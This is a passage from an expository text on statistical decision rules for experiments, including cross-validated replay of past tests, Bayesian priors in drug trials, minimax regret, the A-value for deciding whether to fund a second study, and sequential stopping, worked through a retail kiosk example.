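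### Scoring launch rules on 123 past tests

All these figures depend on a fitted prior. A sceptical manager might prefer to replay the company's past tests under each candidate bar and see which would have earned the most. Scoring each bar by adding up the past estimates of the changes it would have approved is misleading, because a bar of zero always wins by counting every positive estimate and leaving out every negative one. If true effects average −$5,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000, a bar of zero would seem to gain $2,400 per store for each change tested, when it actually loses $830.

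This is the winner's curse again. The same random error that got a change approved also inflates its score. Adding more past tests does not help, because each of them has the same bias. Only larger tests would reduce the bias.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, corrected for this at Netflix with cross-validation:

1. Divide the users in each past test at random into several equal groups.
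2. Leave out one group and apply the rule to the rest, to see which version it would launch.
3. Measure how that version did in the group left out.
4. Repeat for every group and every test, and average the results.

The rule decides whether to launch using data from one set of users, and its decision is scored on different users, so luck in the first set does not carry over to the score. The rule has slightly less data than it would in practice (90% of the users with ten groups, for example), which makes the score a little too low.

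Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 Netflix tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as improvements to its recommendations. The company's main measure of success is slow and noisy, so it decides launches on a proxy, a quicker measure that tends to move with it. They compared three rules:

- the current rule, which launches the version with the largest statistically significant gain on the old proxy
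- the same rule with a new proxy
- a rule that launches the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, if the gain on either proxy is significant

Replaying the tests without a correction put the third rule far ahead of the second. With cross-validation the two were about equal, and both did clearly better than the current rule. Chou and colleagues estimated that the third rule would have raised the cumulative gain on the main measure by 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the third rule, although this result would have failed a conventional 5% test. The possible gain was large and the downside of switching was modest, and in such cases the Bayesian view favours going ahead.

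The 33% is probably somewhat too high. Chou and colleagues also tried other combinations of rules, and choosing the best of several scores brings back a weaker form of the winner's curse. They assume that launches do not change each other's effects, which could fail if two tests try nearly the same idea. All three rules require statistical significance, so the study is evidence for using a better proxy and cross-validation, but not for a significance level near 50%. As Chou and colleagues point out, the same method could compare significance levels on real tests. That would check the eBay, Bing and Netflix calculations more directly than any fitted prior.

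### Pooling in operations research

Operations researchers arrived at a similar idea while studying how to make thousands of small decisions with little data on each, such as how much of every product to stock. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, proved that combining data across such problems can work better than solving them separately, even when the problems are unrelated. The benefit is greatest when there are many problems and little data on each. They demonstrated this benefit with inventory data from a drug store chain.

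The rule in *Synthesizing Evidence* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) pools experiments by moving each estimate and its confidence interval part of the way towards the average estimate across all experiments. The company launches the change if the lower end of the adjusted interval is above zero. Estimates move further when the tests are noisy and when the effects seem similar. In a simulated example with seven tests of ten observations each, the rule launched two helpful changes that separate significance tests missed. It also launched one harmful change, but the total gain was still higher than with separate tests.

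Peng and colleagues present their rule as an alternative to Bayesian methods that keeps the significance level. But when all tests are equally large and noisy and the average estimate is positive, the level drops out of their formula, leaving the Bayesian bar, −m × s²/v, with the average estimate in place of m. When the average is negative, their formulas imply the higher of the Bayesian bar and the ordinary significance bar. A chain whose past changes averaged −$5,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000 would keep a bar of 1.96 standard errors, although the Bayesian bar would be 0.5. The rule is therefore most useful to companies whose changes help on average, but the averages at eBay and Bing were slightly negative.

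Pooling is also useful within one experiment. Under minimax regret, a chain that decides separately for 100 types of store has to toss a coin for every type with no pilot store. With pooling, each type's estimate moves towards the average of all the types, so evidence from one type affects the estimates for the others. Peng and colleagues tested this kind of pooling on data from an online platform. Their method assumes that the effects of different changes add up, and it may have no advantage when the company can launch only a limited number of changes.

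### Priors in drug trials

A drug company usually has a much shorter record of past experiments than Netflix, but that record may be very relevant, especially if it includes an earlier trial of the same drug. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft, explains when sponsors may use such evidence in a trial's main analysis. FDA had already approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, in 2022 after an analysis of its final-stage trial that formally included data from an earlier one. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers accepted data from adults in supporting analyses of trials in children, because the disease works similarly in both groups.

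According to FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, approval in these trials usually depends on the posterior probability that the effect exceeds some threshold, such as zero, rather than on the posterior mean. In the normal model, a positive posterior mean is equivalent to a probability above 50% that the effect is positive, and a regulator may require a much higher probability. With the prior that gave the kiosks a bar of $5,000, requiring a probability of 97.5% would raise the bar to about $32,700. A regulator can use past evidence and still weigh a false approval more heavily than a missed gain.

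Using an earlier trial conflicts with a fixed limit on Type I errors. Suppose the earlier trial was the same size as the new one and its estimate was 1.5 standard errors above zero. If the regulator requires a 97.5% probability of benefit based on both trials, the new trial's estimate needs to be only 1.27 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96. A useless drug would pass the new trial 10% of the time, four times the usual limit of 2.5%. Enforcing that limit on the new trial would raise the bar back to 1.96, and the earlier trial would have no effect.

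The draft therefore no longer requires the limit when the prior is informative. According to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a sponsor and FDA can instead agree to base the criterion on a comparison of benefits and risks, or on a decision analysis that includes the consequences of a wrong decision.

The main worry is that sponsors propose the priors. In a commentary on the draft, the statisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd warned that sponsor-specific priors make trials less objective. Andrew Gelman answered in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that sponsors already choose the statistical model and the effect size they design the trial to detect. He recommends stating the prior openly, justifying it and also reporting the result without it. FDA asks sponsors to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, according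 to its summary of the draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026).

Openness about the prior helps, but sponsors still have an incentive to inflate it. A sponsor who can add half a standard error to the prior mean lowers the bar for free, so by Tetenov's argument a regulator should accept only priors that cost something to produce, such as the result of a trial. Gelman also recommends a default prior centred on zero, under which most effects are small. This prior discounts large estimates without assuming that new drugs usually do harm.

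### When the record misleads

The Bayesian bar has the highest expected payoff only if the prior is right. The next table gives the expected annual gain per store from each bar in the 40-store pilot. The average effect of past changes is −$5,000 in both columns, and only the spread of the effects differs.

| Bar | Effects have a standard deviation of $10,000 | Effects have a standard deviation of $5,000 |
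|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$840 | −$830 |
| $5,000 | +$1,000 | −$330 |
| $16,450 (5% test) | +$570 | +$4 |
| $20,000 | +$400 | +$10 |

If the chain sets its bar at $20,000 and the effects vary more than it thought, it gives up about $600 per store. If it sets the bar at $5,000 and the effects vary less, it gives up about $340. A chain that thought the two cases equally likely would do best with a bar of about $9,000. Uncertainty about the prior is therefore a reason to choose a bar between the two, and the chain can still use its past experiments to set it.

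The risk is greater if the new change does not resemble the old ones. Most of the chain's fifty pilots may have been new shelf layouts and price labels, and a kiosk that replaces staff could gain or lose far more. The maximum expected regret is about $10,500 per store with a bar of $20,000, compared with $1,700 with a bar of zero, and the prior limits regret only if the effect is like those in the record. Sudijono and colleagues advise companies to use a minimax rule or an ordinary significance test for tests unlike past ones, and to launch on any positive result in a programme with no record.

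Someone also has to decide which past tests count as similar. Netflix fitted a separate prior to each of its three programmes, but a company could group its tests in many other ways, and each grouping would give a different bar. A prior based on ten years of tests is also probably too optimistic about the next test, because the gains from changing a product often shrink as the obvious improvements run out.

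Finally, a company's own record has the same weakness as published success rates, since a lower bar might attract worse proposals than those in the record. The company can watch for this by refitting the prior every year or so. If the average drops, the formula will give a higher bar again, though only after the company has launched some of the worse proposals.

A larger pilot makes all these mistakes less costly. With 160 stores, the two priors in the table give bars of $1,250 and $5,000, so the gap between them falls from $15,000 to $3,750. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give an example of a firm whose ideas lose 5% of revenue on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. In a test with 890 of its 1,000 business units, the firm's profit is 0.30% of revenue with the Bayesian bar and 0.27% with a 5% significance test. The choice of bar matters most for organisations with small, noisy pilots,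 which often have the fewest past experiments to learn from.

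## The case for deferring the decision until a second study

An organisation with a small, noisy pilot and no record of similar experiments can run a second pilot before deciding. The rules considered so far allow only approval or the status quo, so an estimate below the bar counts against the change even when the pilot was too small to show much. Epanomeritakis and Viviano argue that "not significant" should often mean "find out more", a reading they trace to Fisher. They turn this reading into a decision rule by including the cost of collecting more evidence.

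For example, someone who judged the early trial of lopinavir–ritonavir for COVID-19 inconclusive would have asked for a larger trial, which RECOVERY provided.

### Approve, reject or pay for more data

Suppose the retail chain's 40-store pilot gave an estimate X with a standard error s of $10,000. The chain can install the kiosks, keep the old checkouts, or pay c for a second pilot. The second pilot would give an independent estimate of the same effect, with its own standard error, and the chain would then have to choose between the kiosks and the old checkouts.

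The cost c has the same units as the effect. If a second pilot costs $90,000 and the decision covers 360 stores for one year, c is $250 per store per year. If the decision covers five years, c is $50 per store per year.

Regret now has two parts. The chain loses the size of the effect if its final decision is wrong, and it loses c if it ran the second pilot. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that exactly one rule minimises the maximum regret:

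approve now if X ≥ T

keep the status quo now if X ≤ −T

run the second study if X is between −T and T

After a second study, the chain averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and approves if the average is positive. The next table gives the two bars for the kiosks at different costs.

| Cost c, per store | Total for 360 stores, one year | Bars if the second pilot is as precise as the first | Bars if the second pilot reveals the exact effect |
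|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $90,000 | ±$8,800 | ±$55,640 |
| $500 | $180,000 | ±$5,640 | ±$27,570 |
| $1,000 | $360,000 | ±$2,650 | ±$12,950 |
| $1,500 | $540,000 | ±$1,090 | ±$7,610 |
| $2,500 | $900,000 | 0 | ±$2,800 |
| $4,000 | $1,440,000 | 0 | 0 |

The bars move apart as the second pilot gets cheaper or more precise, so the chain defers more often. If more data cost nothing, it would always defer. The bars meet at zero when an equally precise second pilot costs about a fifth of a standard error, or $2,100 per store. Above that cost, further study is too expensive, so the chain never defers and follows the empirical success rule, approving any positive estimate.

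The conventional bar of 1.96 standard errors is also a special case, but a less plausible one. If the second pilot is as precise as the first, 1.96 is the right bar only when c is 0.15% of a standard error. For the kiosks, that is $15 per store, or $5,400 in total, which would not pay for a trial in 40 stores. If the second pilot would reveal the exact effect, 1.96 is the right bar when the cost is about $690 per store, or $250,000 in total.

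The rule also gives little protection against false approvals. A change with no effect is as likely to end with a positive average as a negative one, so the chain approves it half the time, just as it would with a bar of zero. A strong result only lets the chain decide sooner. If the managers count a loss more heavily than an equal missed gain, they can add Tetenov's weight K to the model. The rule then still has two bars, but at different distances from zero.

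### The break-even cost of a second study

The cost of a second study is often unknown when the results of the first come out. Epanomeritakis and Viviano therefore suggest reporting the abstention value, or A-value, which is the smallest cost c at which the minimax regret rule decides immediately. A decision maker should defer if a second study would cost less than the A-value, and otherwise go by the sign of the estimate. Calculating the A-value requires only the estimate, its standard error and the precision of the proposed second study. If nobody has designed that study yet, Epanomeritakis and Viviano recommend assuming it will be as precise as the first.

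Suppose the kiosk pilot estimates a gain of $8,800 per store, or 0.88 standard errors. The A-value in the table is $250 per store, or $90,000 for the 360 stores over one year.

The $250 can be derived from the least favourable prior, which at this cost puts equal odds on effects of about +$5,400 and −$5,400. After an estimate of +$8,800, the chance that the kiosks help is 72%, so approving now carries a 28% chance of losing $5,400 per store. If the chain runs the second pilot, it will reject the kiosks when the second estimate is below −$8,800 and approve them when it is above. It would wrongly reject them 8% of the time if they help, and wrongly approve them 63% of the time if they do harm. The second pilot therefore lowers the overall chance of a mistake from 27.9% to 23.3%, and 4.6% of $5,400 is about $250.

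The gain is small because a second pilot of the same size seldom reverses a decision. Still, the option to defer is useful before the chain has seen any data. If a second pilot costs $250 per store, the option lowers the maximum expected regret from $1,700 to about $1,380, including the cost of the second pilot.

The A-value rises with the p-value, because weak evidence leaves more to learn. It also depends on how large the possible losses are. If two studies have the same p-value but one has twice the standard error, that study has twice the A-value, because effects twice as large could have gone undetected. An estimate of $4,400 from a first pilot with 160 stores would have the same p-value as the estimate of $8,800 from 40 stores, but an A-value of only $125 per store.

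### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated A-values for 42 randomised evaluations of programmes that give poor households money without conditions. The outcome was monthly household consumption per $100 transferred. To convert the results into dollars, they imagined a $10 million rollout that gives $1,000 to each of 10,000 households and changes their consumption for a year. They assumed a second study would be as precise as the original.

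The median A-value was about $3,500, and a quarter of the programmes had an A-value of $15 or less. A study in a poor country costs far more than either amount, so for most programmes the existing evidence is enough to act on. The mean was $310,000 because of a few very noisy evaluations. If a second study cost $500,000, it would be worth buying for three programmes, in Nepal (A-value $6.8 million), Kenya ($3.4 million) and Ghana ($1.4 million). These three account for about 90% of the total A-value across all 42 programmes.

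The number of programmes that qualify depends on the size of the rollout and the price of the study. With a $20 million rollout and a study costing $250,000, seven would qualify. Subtracting administrative costs of 24% of the transfers moves many estimates closer to zero, which raises the median to about $15,700. Three programmes still qualify at $500,000.

A funding agency with money for ten second studies could fund them for the ten programmes with the highest A-values. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that when there are many programmes, this rule does almost as well in the worst case as any other way of spending the same budget. They compared it with three alternatives.

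Choosing the ten programmes with the largest p-values gives eight of the same programmes as choosing by A-value. In one disagreement, ranking by p-value favours a study in Kenya, with a p-value of 0.38, over one in Bangladesh, with a p-value of 0.28. But the Bangladeshi study has a standard error ten times as large, so a mistake there could be much more costly. Its A-value is $198,000, compared with $30,000 for the Kenyan study.

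Picking the ten programmes with the largest standard errors gives five of the same ten. This ranking includes a programme in Rwanda whose estimate is very noisy but so large (p = 0.006) that more data would probably not change the decision. Its A-value is about $1,300. The ranking leaves out a programme in Mexico whose estimate is precise but very close to zero, and whose A-value is about $105,000.

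**Empirical Bayes.** This method estimates a prior from all 42 programmes, as an internet company might from its past tests, and ranks programmes by the expected gain from a second study. Again, five of the ten are the same, but Nepal, which has the highest A-value, is near the bottom of the empirical Bayes ranking. The Nepalese estimate is a loss of $3.90 a month per $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37. The fitted prior has a mean of about $3 and a standard deviation of about $2, so the estimate hardly changes the posterior mean, and another equally noisy study would hardly change it either.

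I think the empirical Bayes ranking is more sensible about Nepal. The A-value does not need a prior, but its formula assumes that effects of at least 0.76 standard errors are possible in either direction. For Nepal, that means a change in consumption of $28 a month, or about $340 over a year, for every $100 a household received. For the Kenyan programme it means about $134. Cash transfers are unlikely to have effects that large, so at least two of the three highest A-values are probably too high. Ghana's figure of $74 is more believable. Someone who knows a limit on the possible effects should include it in the calculation, which would lower the A-values of the noisiest studies most.

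Epanomeritakis and Viviano also ran simulations based on the 42 programmes. With administrative costs, choosing by A-value produced higher welfare than every alternative at each budget from five to twenty studies. Without those costs, it did best for budgets below 13 studies and about as well as p-values above that. However, they set each programme's true effect equal to its estimate. Estimates vary more than true effects do, so the simulated programmes include implausibly large gains and losses in the noisiest studies. This favours the A-value over a method that discounts such extreme estimates.

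### From Wald's test to stopping at any moment

Deciding whether to run a second pilot is a simple version of a problem that Wald studied during the Second World War. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the experimenter checks the data after every observation instead of waiting for a planned number. To decide between two possible effects, the experimenter calculates how many times more likely the data are under one than under the other. The experiment continues until this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit.

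Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof covers tests that decide between two specific effect sizes, so it does not establish when to stop if the kiosks might gain or lose any amount.

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) replaced error rates with costs. At each stage, the experimenter either stops and acts or pays for another observation, and a wrong action also has a cost. Epanomeritakis and Viviano adapt this reasoning to show that the best rule has two bars.

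The modern result for continuous monitoring comes from Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*. The experimenter pays a constant amount per observation, can divide participants between two options in any way, and can stop at any moment. The effect may be of any size, and the aim is to minimise maximum regret, including the cost of the data. The best policy has three parts:

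1. Divide participants in proportion to how variable the outcome is under each option. If the variability is the same, split them evenly. The results so far and the cost of sampling make no difference to the split.
2. Stop when the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the number of observations, reaches a fixed threshold in either direction.
3. Choose the option with the higher average.

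Suppose the chain adds stores to its pilot a few at a time, with half of them getting kiosks, and the threshold is $400,000. It would stop at 20 stores if the difference in yearly profit was $20,000 per store, at 40 stores if it was $10,000, and at 80 stores if it was $5,000. In standard errors, these differences are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7, so the longer the pilot runs, the weaker the evidence it needs. In Adusumilli's formula, the threshold is proportional to

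(σ₁ + σ₀)^(4/3) / c^(1/3)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome under the two options and c is the cost of one observation. A threshold of $400,000 is about right if each extra pilot store costs $7,000 and the decision covers 360 stores for a year. If each store cost eight times as much, the threshold would halve.

Under the least favourable prior, this policy picks the worse option about 23% of the time, whatever each observation costs. When observations cost less, the experiment runs longer, but the least favourable effects are also smaller and harder to detect. Adusumilli calculates that stopping early takes about 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size experiment with the same expected regret.

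When results arrive in batches, the continuous rule is only an approximation, but Adusumilli shows that its maximum regret is close to the lowest possible if there are many batches. With only two batches, the chain should use the bars that Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculated. They also extend their rule to several rounds. In their five-round example, the bars move closer together as fewer chances to learn remain, and in the last round the chain decides by the sign of the combined estimate.

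Minimax regret and Bayesian rules differ most when a long experiment still shows almost no difference. Adusumilli explains that under a normal prior, this result suggests the two options are about equally good, so the experimenter should stop and pick either. The minimax regret rule is based on a least favourable prior with only two possible effects, both worth detecting, so the experimenter treats the result as noise and continues. This is also why the A-value is highest when the estimate is exactly zero.

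A second study is reasonable for kiosks, where effects worth several thousand dollars per store are quite possible and the pilot is too small to detect them. It makes less sense at a company like Bing, where most changes have almost no effect. An estimate close to zero there usually means the decision matters little, and a second test would take users away from testing another idea.

### What waiting costs

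In the model, a second study has a fixed cost that does not depend on how well the change works. But the organisation keeps the status quo while the study runs, so it loses the benefit for that time if the change is good. Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave this loss out. They consider that a fair approximation when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy, and give anti-poverty programmes and drug approvals as examples.

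The approximation is poor for the kiosks. After an estimate of +$8,800, the kiosks had a 72% chance of gaining $5,400 per store a year and a 28% chance of losing as much under the least favourable prior, so their expected gain is about $2,400 per store a year. If the second pilot takes a year, the chain gives up that amount for a decision that is better by $250 per store in each later year. Even if the second pilot were free, the chain would need almost ten years of use to make up for the delay.

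The loss can be much larger in medicine. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also apply the A-value to aspirin after a stroke, using a trial of about 19,000 patients split into eight groups by age and sex. The confidence interval for every group includes zero. If another trial with 1,000 patients costs $42 million, their rule recommends aspirin immediately for three groups and the trial for the other five. They assume that each group has 10,000 new patients a year and value a life at $14.2 million. If aspirin raised survival in one of these groups by one percentage point, a year's delay would lead to 100 more deaths, a loss of $1.4 billion, more than thirty times the cost of the trial.

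The chain loses nothing by waiting if it would otherwise have kept its old checkouts. Losses from delay are therefore a reason to lower the bar for approving now, but not to reject sooner. The chain can also avoid most of the delay by installing kiosks in most stores and keeping the rest without them as a comparison group. It can then collect the extra evidence while getting any benefit from the kiosks, provided it can remove them cheaply if they turn out badly.

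Older models include a loss that depends on the size of the effect, but they count only the people in the experiment. Maurice (1959) assumed that half the sample gets the worse option and that sampling causes no other loss. Colton (1963) did much the same for medical trials, counting only whether each patient receives the better or the worse treatment. In these models, the loss from a trial is close to zero when the two treatments are nearly equal and large when one is much better.

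### Does the second study measure the same effect?

The rule also assumes that the second study estimates the same Δ as the first. If the chain runs its second pilot a year later, customers may have become used to kiosks elsewhere, or the available stores may be different. Suppose the effect in the second pilot differs from the effect in the rollout by a random amount with a standard deviation of $10,000. A second pilot with 40 stores is then only half as informative as it looks, and the A-value of the $8,800 estimate falls from $250 to a little over $100 per store.

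If the distribution of a study's bias is known, Epanomeritakis and Viviano can subtract its average from the estimate, but they don't deal with a bias of unknown size. An unknown bias matters most when both pilots share it, for example because the same enthusiastic managers volunteered their stores each time. The chain would then have paid for a second pilot that repeated the first one's mistake, and the agreement between the two estimates would look like strong evidence. A second study in different stores, run by different people, is worth more than its standard error suggests, even if it costs more to set up.

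## Judging the rule in advance or the decision after the data

The A-value relies on a least favourable prior, which does not draw on what the chain knows about kiosks. Minimax regret evaluates a rule before the pilot, by its average results over all the pilots the chain might run. A Bayesian waits for the estimate and then chooses the decision with the higher expected payoff. The two approaches often agree, but they can differ sharply when the pilot's groups are unequal or there are more than two options.

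### A guarantee for the method

With a bar of zero, the chain's maximum expected regret is $1,700 per store. That figure is the same whether the pilot's estimate is +$500, which is weak evidence for the rollout, or +$30,000, which is strong evidence. Opocher stresses that the guarantee covers the method of producing a recommendation, not the recommendation itself.

A Bayesian plan has no such gap, because its average payoff splits into separate terms:

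average payoff = sum over possible estimates of (chance of the estimate × expected payoff of the decision made after it)

The best overall plan therefore specifies the best decision for each possible estimate, so a Bayesian never wants to abandon it when the data arrive. Economists call this dynamic consistency.

A worst case does not split up this way, because the effect at which a rule does worst depends on what the rule does after every possible estimate. The chain also can't use the pilot by repeating the worst-case calculation afterward. In the normal model any effect could have produced any estimate, so the pilot rules out no effects and the worst case is the same as if the chain had never run it.

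*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, by the economists Cheaheon Lim and Yechan Park, offers a way to judge a minimax regret decision after seeing the data. Lim and Park prove that the minimax regret rule always makes the decision that is best under its least favourable prior, updated by Bayes' rule. The rule's guarantee holds even if nobody believes that prior, but they suggest asking whether a reasonable person could accept the updated prior as a ground for the decision.

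For the kiosks, the prior puts equal odds on a gain of $7,500 and a loss of $7,500. After an estimate of +$50,000, a gain is almost certain under the updated prior, but its size is still exactly $7,500. The estimate would then have to be more than four standard errors too high, which is hard to believe. This doesn't affect the decision, because the chain should approve whether the gain is $7,500 or $50,000.

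### When one group is much larger

The mismatch does more damage in trials that assign each patient by coin toss and so leave the size of the groups to chance. Stoye found the minimax regret rule for such trials when each patient either recovers or does not. The rule counts a recovery on the new treatment or a failure on the old one as a vote for the new treatment, and the other two results as votes for the old one. The doctor adopts the treatment with more votes. Because of the coin toss, the chance that a patient's result is a vote for the new treatment is 1/2 + Δ/2, where Δ is the new treatment's recovery rate minus the old one's, however high or low the rates are.

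In an example that Masten credits to Manski, 1,000 patients happen to get the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The new treatment gets 549 votes, from its 99 recoveries and the 450 patients who did not recover on the old one. The old treatment gets 551, from its 550 recoveries and the one patient who did not recover on the new one. The rule therefore keeps the old treatment, although the estimated gain from the new one is 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. If the labels were swapped, the rule would adopt a new treatment whose recovery rate was 44 points lower.

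Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for a trial of this size assumes that the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 points. Stoye's version sets the rates at 48.9% and 51.1%, with either treatment equally likely to have the higher one. Updated with these data, it gives the old treatment a 52% chance of being better. Someone who had just seen 99 out of 100 patients recover on the new treatment would not accept that as a reason to choose the old one.

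Coin tosses would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, but when successes are rare, a small imbalance is enough to make the rule pick the option with the lower success rate. Suppose a website sends each of 1,000 visitors to an old or a new page by coin toss. The new page gets 520 visitors, of whom 52 buy something, and the old page gets 480, of whom 33 buy. A split at least this uneven happens about one time in five. The new page's sales rate is 10% against 6.9%, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. But the rule keeps the old page, because the new page has only 499 votes, 52 from its buyers and 447 from old-page visitors who bought nothing. More than nine visitors in ten buy nothing and count as votes against the page they saw, which puts the page with more visitors at a disadvantage. If the two pages' results were exchanged, the rule would launch the new page even though it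 had sold less.

The website would lose almost nothing by using the empirical success rule instead of the vote. With 1,000 visitors, both rules have a maximum regret of about 0.54 percentage points. The empirical success rule reaches that maximum only when about half of all visitors buy. When a tenth of them buy, its expected regret stays below about 0.32 points, while the vote's can still reach 0.54.

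### Eighteen subgroups in Saudi Arabia

Lim and Park looked for the same problem in real data from a 2020 study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. Most Saudi men in that experiment privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers corrected this belief for a random half of 500 men. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service instead of taking a cash bonus, compared with 23.5% of the others.

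Lim and Park used twelve characteristics, such as education and the wife's employment, to form 18,291 overlapping subgroups, each with at least five men who got the information and five who didn't. They then worked out which subgroups each rule would give the information to. In 18 distinct subgroups, the minimax regret rule withholds it although a one-sided test approves it. The test approves it at the 5% level in 2 of these and only at the 10% level in the other 16. One of the 18 consists of 46 men who had few friends among the participants, whose wives had no job, and who gave very low guesses of other men's support. Seven of the 30 men with the information signed up, against one of the 16 without it (p = 0.041). Under the minimax regret rule, the vote was 22 for the information and 24 against.

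These eighteen subgroups are few, and the test may be wrong about some of them, because some significant results among thousands of subgroups are due to chance. The comparison with the empirical success rule is more informative. The two rules lead to different decisions in 1,546 subgroups, or about 8%. The minimax regret rule withholds the information despite a positive estimate in 994 of these and provides it despite a negative estimate in 552. The kind of disagreement that Manski holds against testing is far more common. In 10,304 subgroups, the minimax regret rule provides the information and a 5% test does not.

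### The empirical success rule has trouble too

Stoye's rule is best only for a doctor who adopts it before knowing the group sizes. Masten (2023), in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, calculated the maximum regret of several rules when the sizes are known.

| Patients in the two groups | Stoye's vote | Empirical success rule | Rates pulled towards one half |
|---|---|---|---|
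| 3 and 3 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.108 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.143 | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.309 | 0.192 | 0.111 |

The empirical success rule does well with 10 and 20 patients but badly when one group is tiny. With one patient in each group, its maximum regret is 0.125. Adding 19 patients to one of the groups raises it to 0.192, so the extra data make the rule worse.

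Suppose the old treatment cures 90% of patients and the new one 45%, and a trial gives the old treatment to 20 patients and the new one to a single patient. If that single patient recovers, the new treatment has a perfect record, which the old treatment can match only if all 20 of its patients recover. That happens 12% of the time, so the rule adopts the worse treatment in about 42% of trials. With one patient on each treatment, it would do so in 27.5% of trials, because both treatments would often have a perfect record and a coin toss would decide.

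The last column in the table is a Bayesian rule that starts from a belief that each recovery rate is around one half. It estimates the rate as

(recoveries + ½√n) / (n + √n)

where n is the number of patients on that treatment. One recovery in one patient counts as 75% and 18 recoveries in 20 count as 83%, so the rule keeps the old treatment. Masten found that this rule is usually the best of the three, and that its advantage over the empirical success rule grows as the groups become more unequal. Nobody had yet found the exact minimax regret rule for groups of fixed, unequal size.

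The normal model's bar of zero is a good approximation for two groups of twenty stores, but not when one group has only one store. The simplest remedy is to make the groups equal in size. Manski and Tetenov prove that, for a given total number of stores, their guarantees for the empirical success rule are tightest with equal groups.

### A third option that changes the choice

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection to minimax regret, which applies even without data. Under minimax regret, adding an option that is not chosen can change the choice between the others.

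Suppose the chain can refurbish its staffed checkouts (A) or add a few kiosks (B). The payoffs, in thousands of dollars per store, depend on whether customers take to kiosks. Later a supplier offers to replace every checkout with a kiosk (C).

| Option | Payoff if customers like kiosks | Payoff if they don't | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
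| B | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 0 | – | 10 |

Minimax regret picks A when only A and B are available, but it picks B when C is added. Although the chain doesn't want C, adding it raises the best available payoff from 6 to 12 if customers like kiosks, and so doubles the regret of A in that case.

A defender can answer that regret measures missed opportunities, and adding C creates another opportunity to miss. But then a supplier could sell more of B by adding a design it never expects to sell. This would not sway a Bayesian, because an option's expected payoff does not depend on what else is for sale. In this example, a Bayesian would never choose B from the three, because either A or C has a higher expected payoff than B, whatever the probability that customers like kiosks.

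Splitting the stores between options only partly solves this problem. With A and B alone, the minimax regret split puts B in 46% of stores. With C added, the chain would use A in 45% of stores and C in 55%, so C is now an option the chain uses. But if C lost 100 when customers dislike kiosks, the chain would never install it, yet including it on the list would still raise B's share from 46% to 92%.

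### Reasons to bind oneself in advance

Organisations often have good reasons to commit to a rule before they see the data. Managers who are free to reconsider can usually find a reason to approve a project they like. A regulator's bar deters sponsors of useless drugs only if they expect the regulator to apply it. Lim and Park allow for this, and say that the minimax regret rule lacks credibility unless something outside the decision maker enforces it.

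This argument supports committing to some rule, which could equally be the empirical success rule or a Bayesian bar. Committing to Stoye's vote also gains the chain very little. With six patients, the maximum regret is about 0.07 under the vote with coin tosses and about 0.07 with three patients in each group.

### Rules that stay convincing afterwards

Another reply is to keep the worst-case reasoning but apply it after seeing the data, and to fewer possible effects. The decision maker calculates a confidence interval and chooses as if the true effect lay inside it, which Manski calls as-if optimisation. Suppose the kiosk pilot estimates a gain of $2,000 per store, with a 95% interval from −$17,600 to +$21,600. The largest regret within the interval is $17,600 if the chain approves and $21,600 if it does not, so it approves.

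The midpoint of the interval is the estimate, so this rule approves any positive estimate, whatever the confidence level and however unequal the groups. It approves whenever a significance test does, which removes all 18 disagreements in the Saudi data. But it is the same empirical success rule that did badly in Masten's most lopsided trials.

When the chain has several sources of evidence, as-if optimisation depends on more than the sign of one estimate. Suppose a foreign pilot estimates a gain of $50,000 per store and a domestic one a loss of $500, each with a standard error of $10,000. The managers are sure that the effect in the rollout is within $20,000 of the effect abroad and within $10,000 of the effect in the domestic pilot. Lim and Park show that under minimax regret, the managers ignore the foreign pilot and reject the kiosks. Under as-if optimisation, they consider only the effects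 that fit both pilots, roughly $10,400 to $29,100, and approve the kiosks because these are all gains.

Lim and Park also propose a general criterion. The decision maker assigns a probability to each result the pilot might produce and, for each result, specifies which beliefs about the effect would be reasonable. They then choose the rule whose worst-case regret, averaged over the results, is lowest. Because the average has a separate term for each result, the rule is still the best choice after the pilot, whatever the result. Someone who has read many evaluations of cash transfers may find it easier to say what results such studies tend to report than to state a prior for the true effects.

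As-if optimisation fits this framework, with the confidence interval as the set of reasonable beliefs. So does ordinary Bayesian choice, with a single belief. Opocher similarly suggests recalculating the worst case using only the possibilities that the data leave open. The weak point is the choice of set, because the criterion is consistent whichever set the decision maker names, and so consistency does not help to choose a good one.

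### The Bayesian needs a believable prior too

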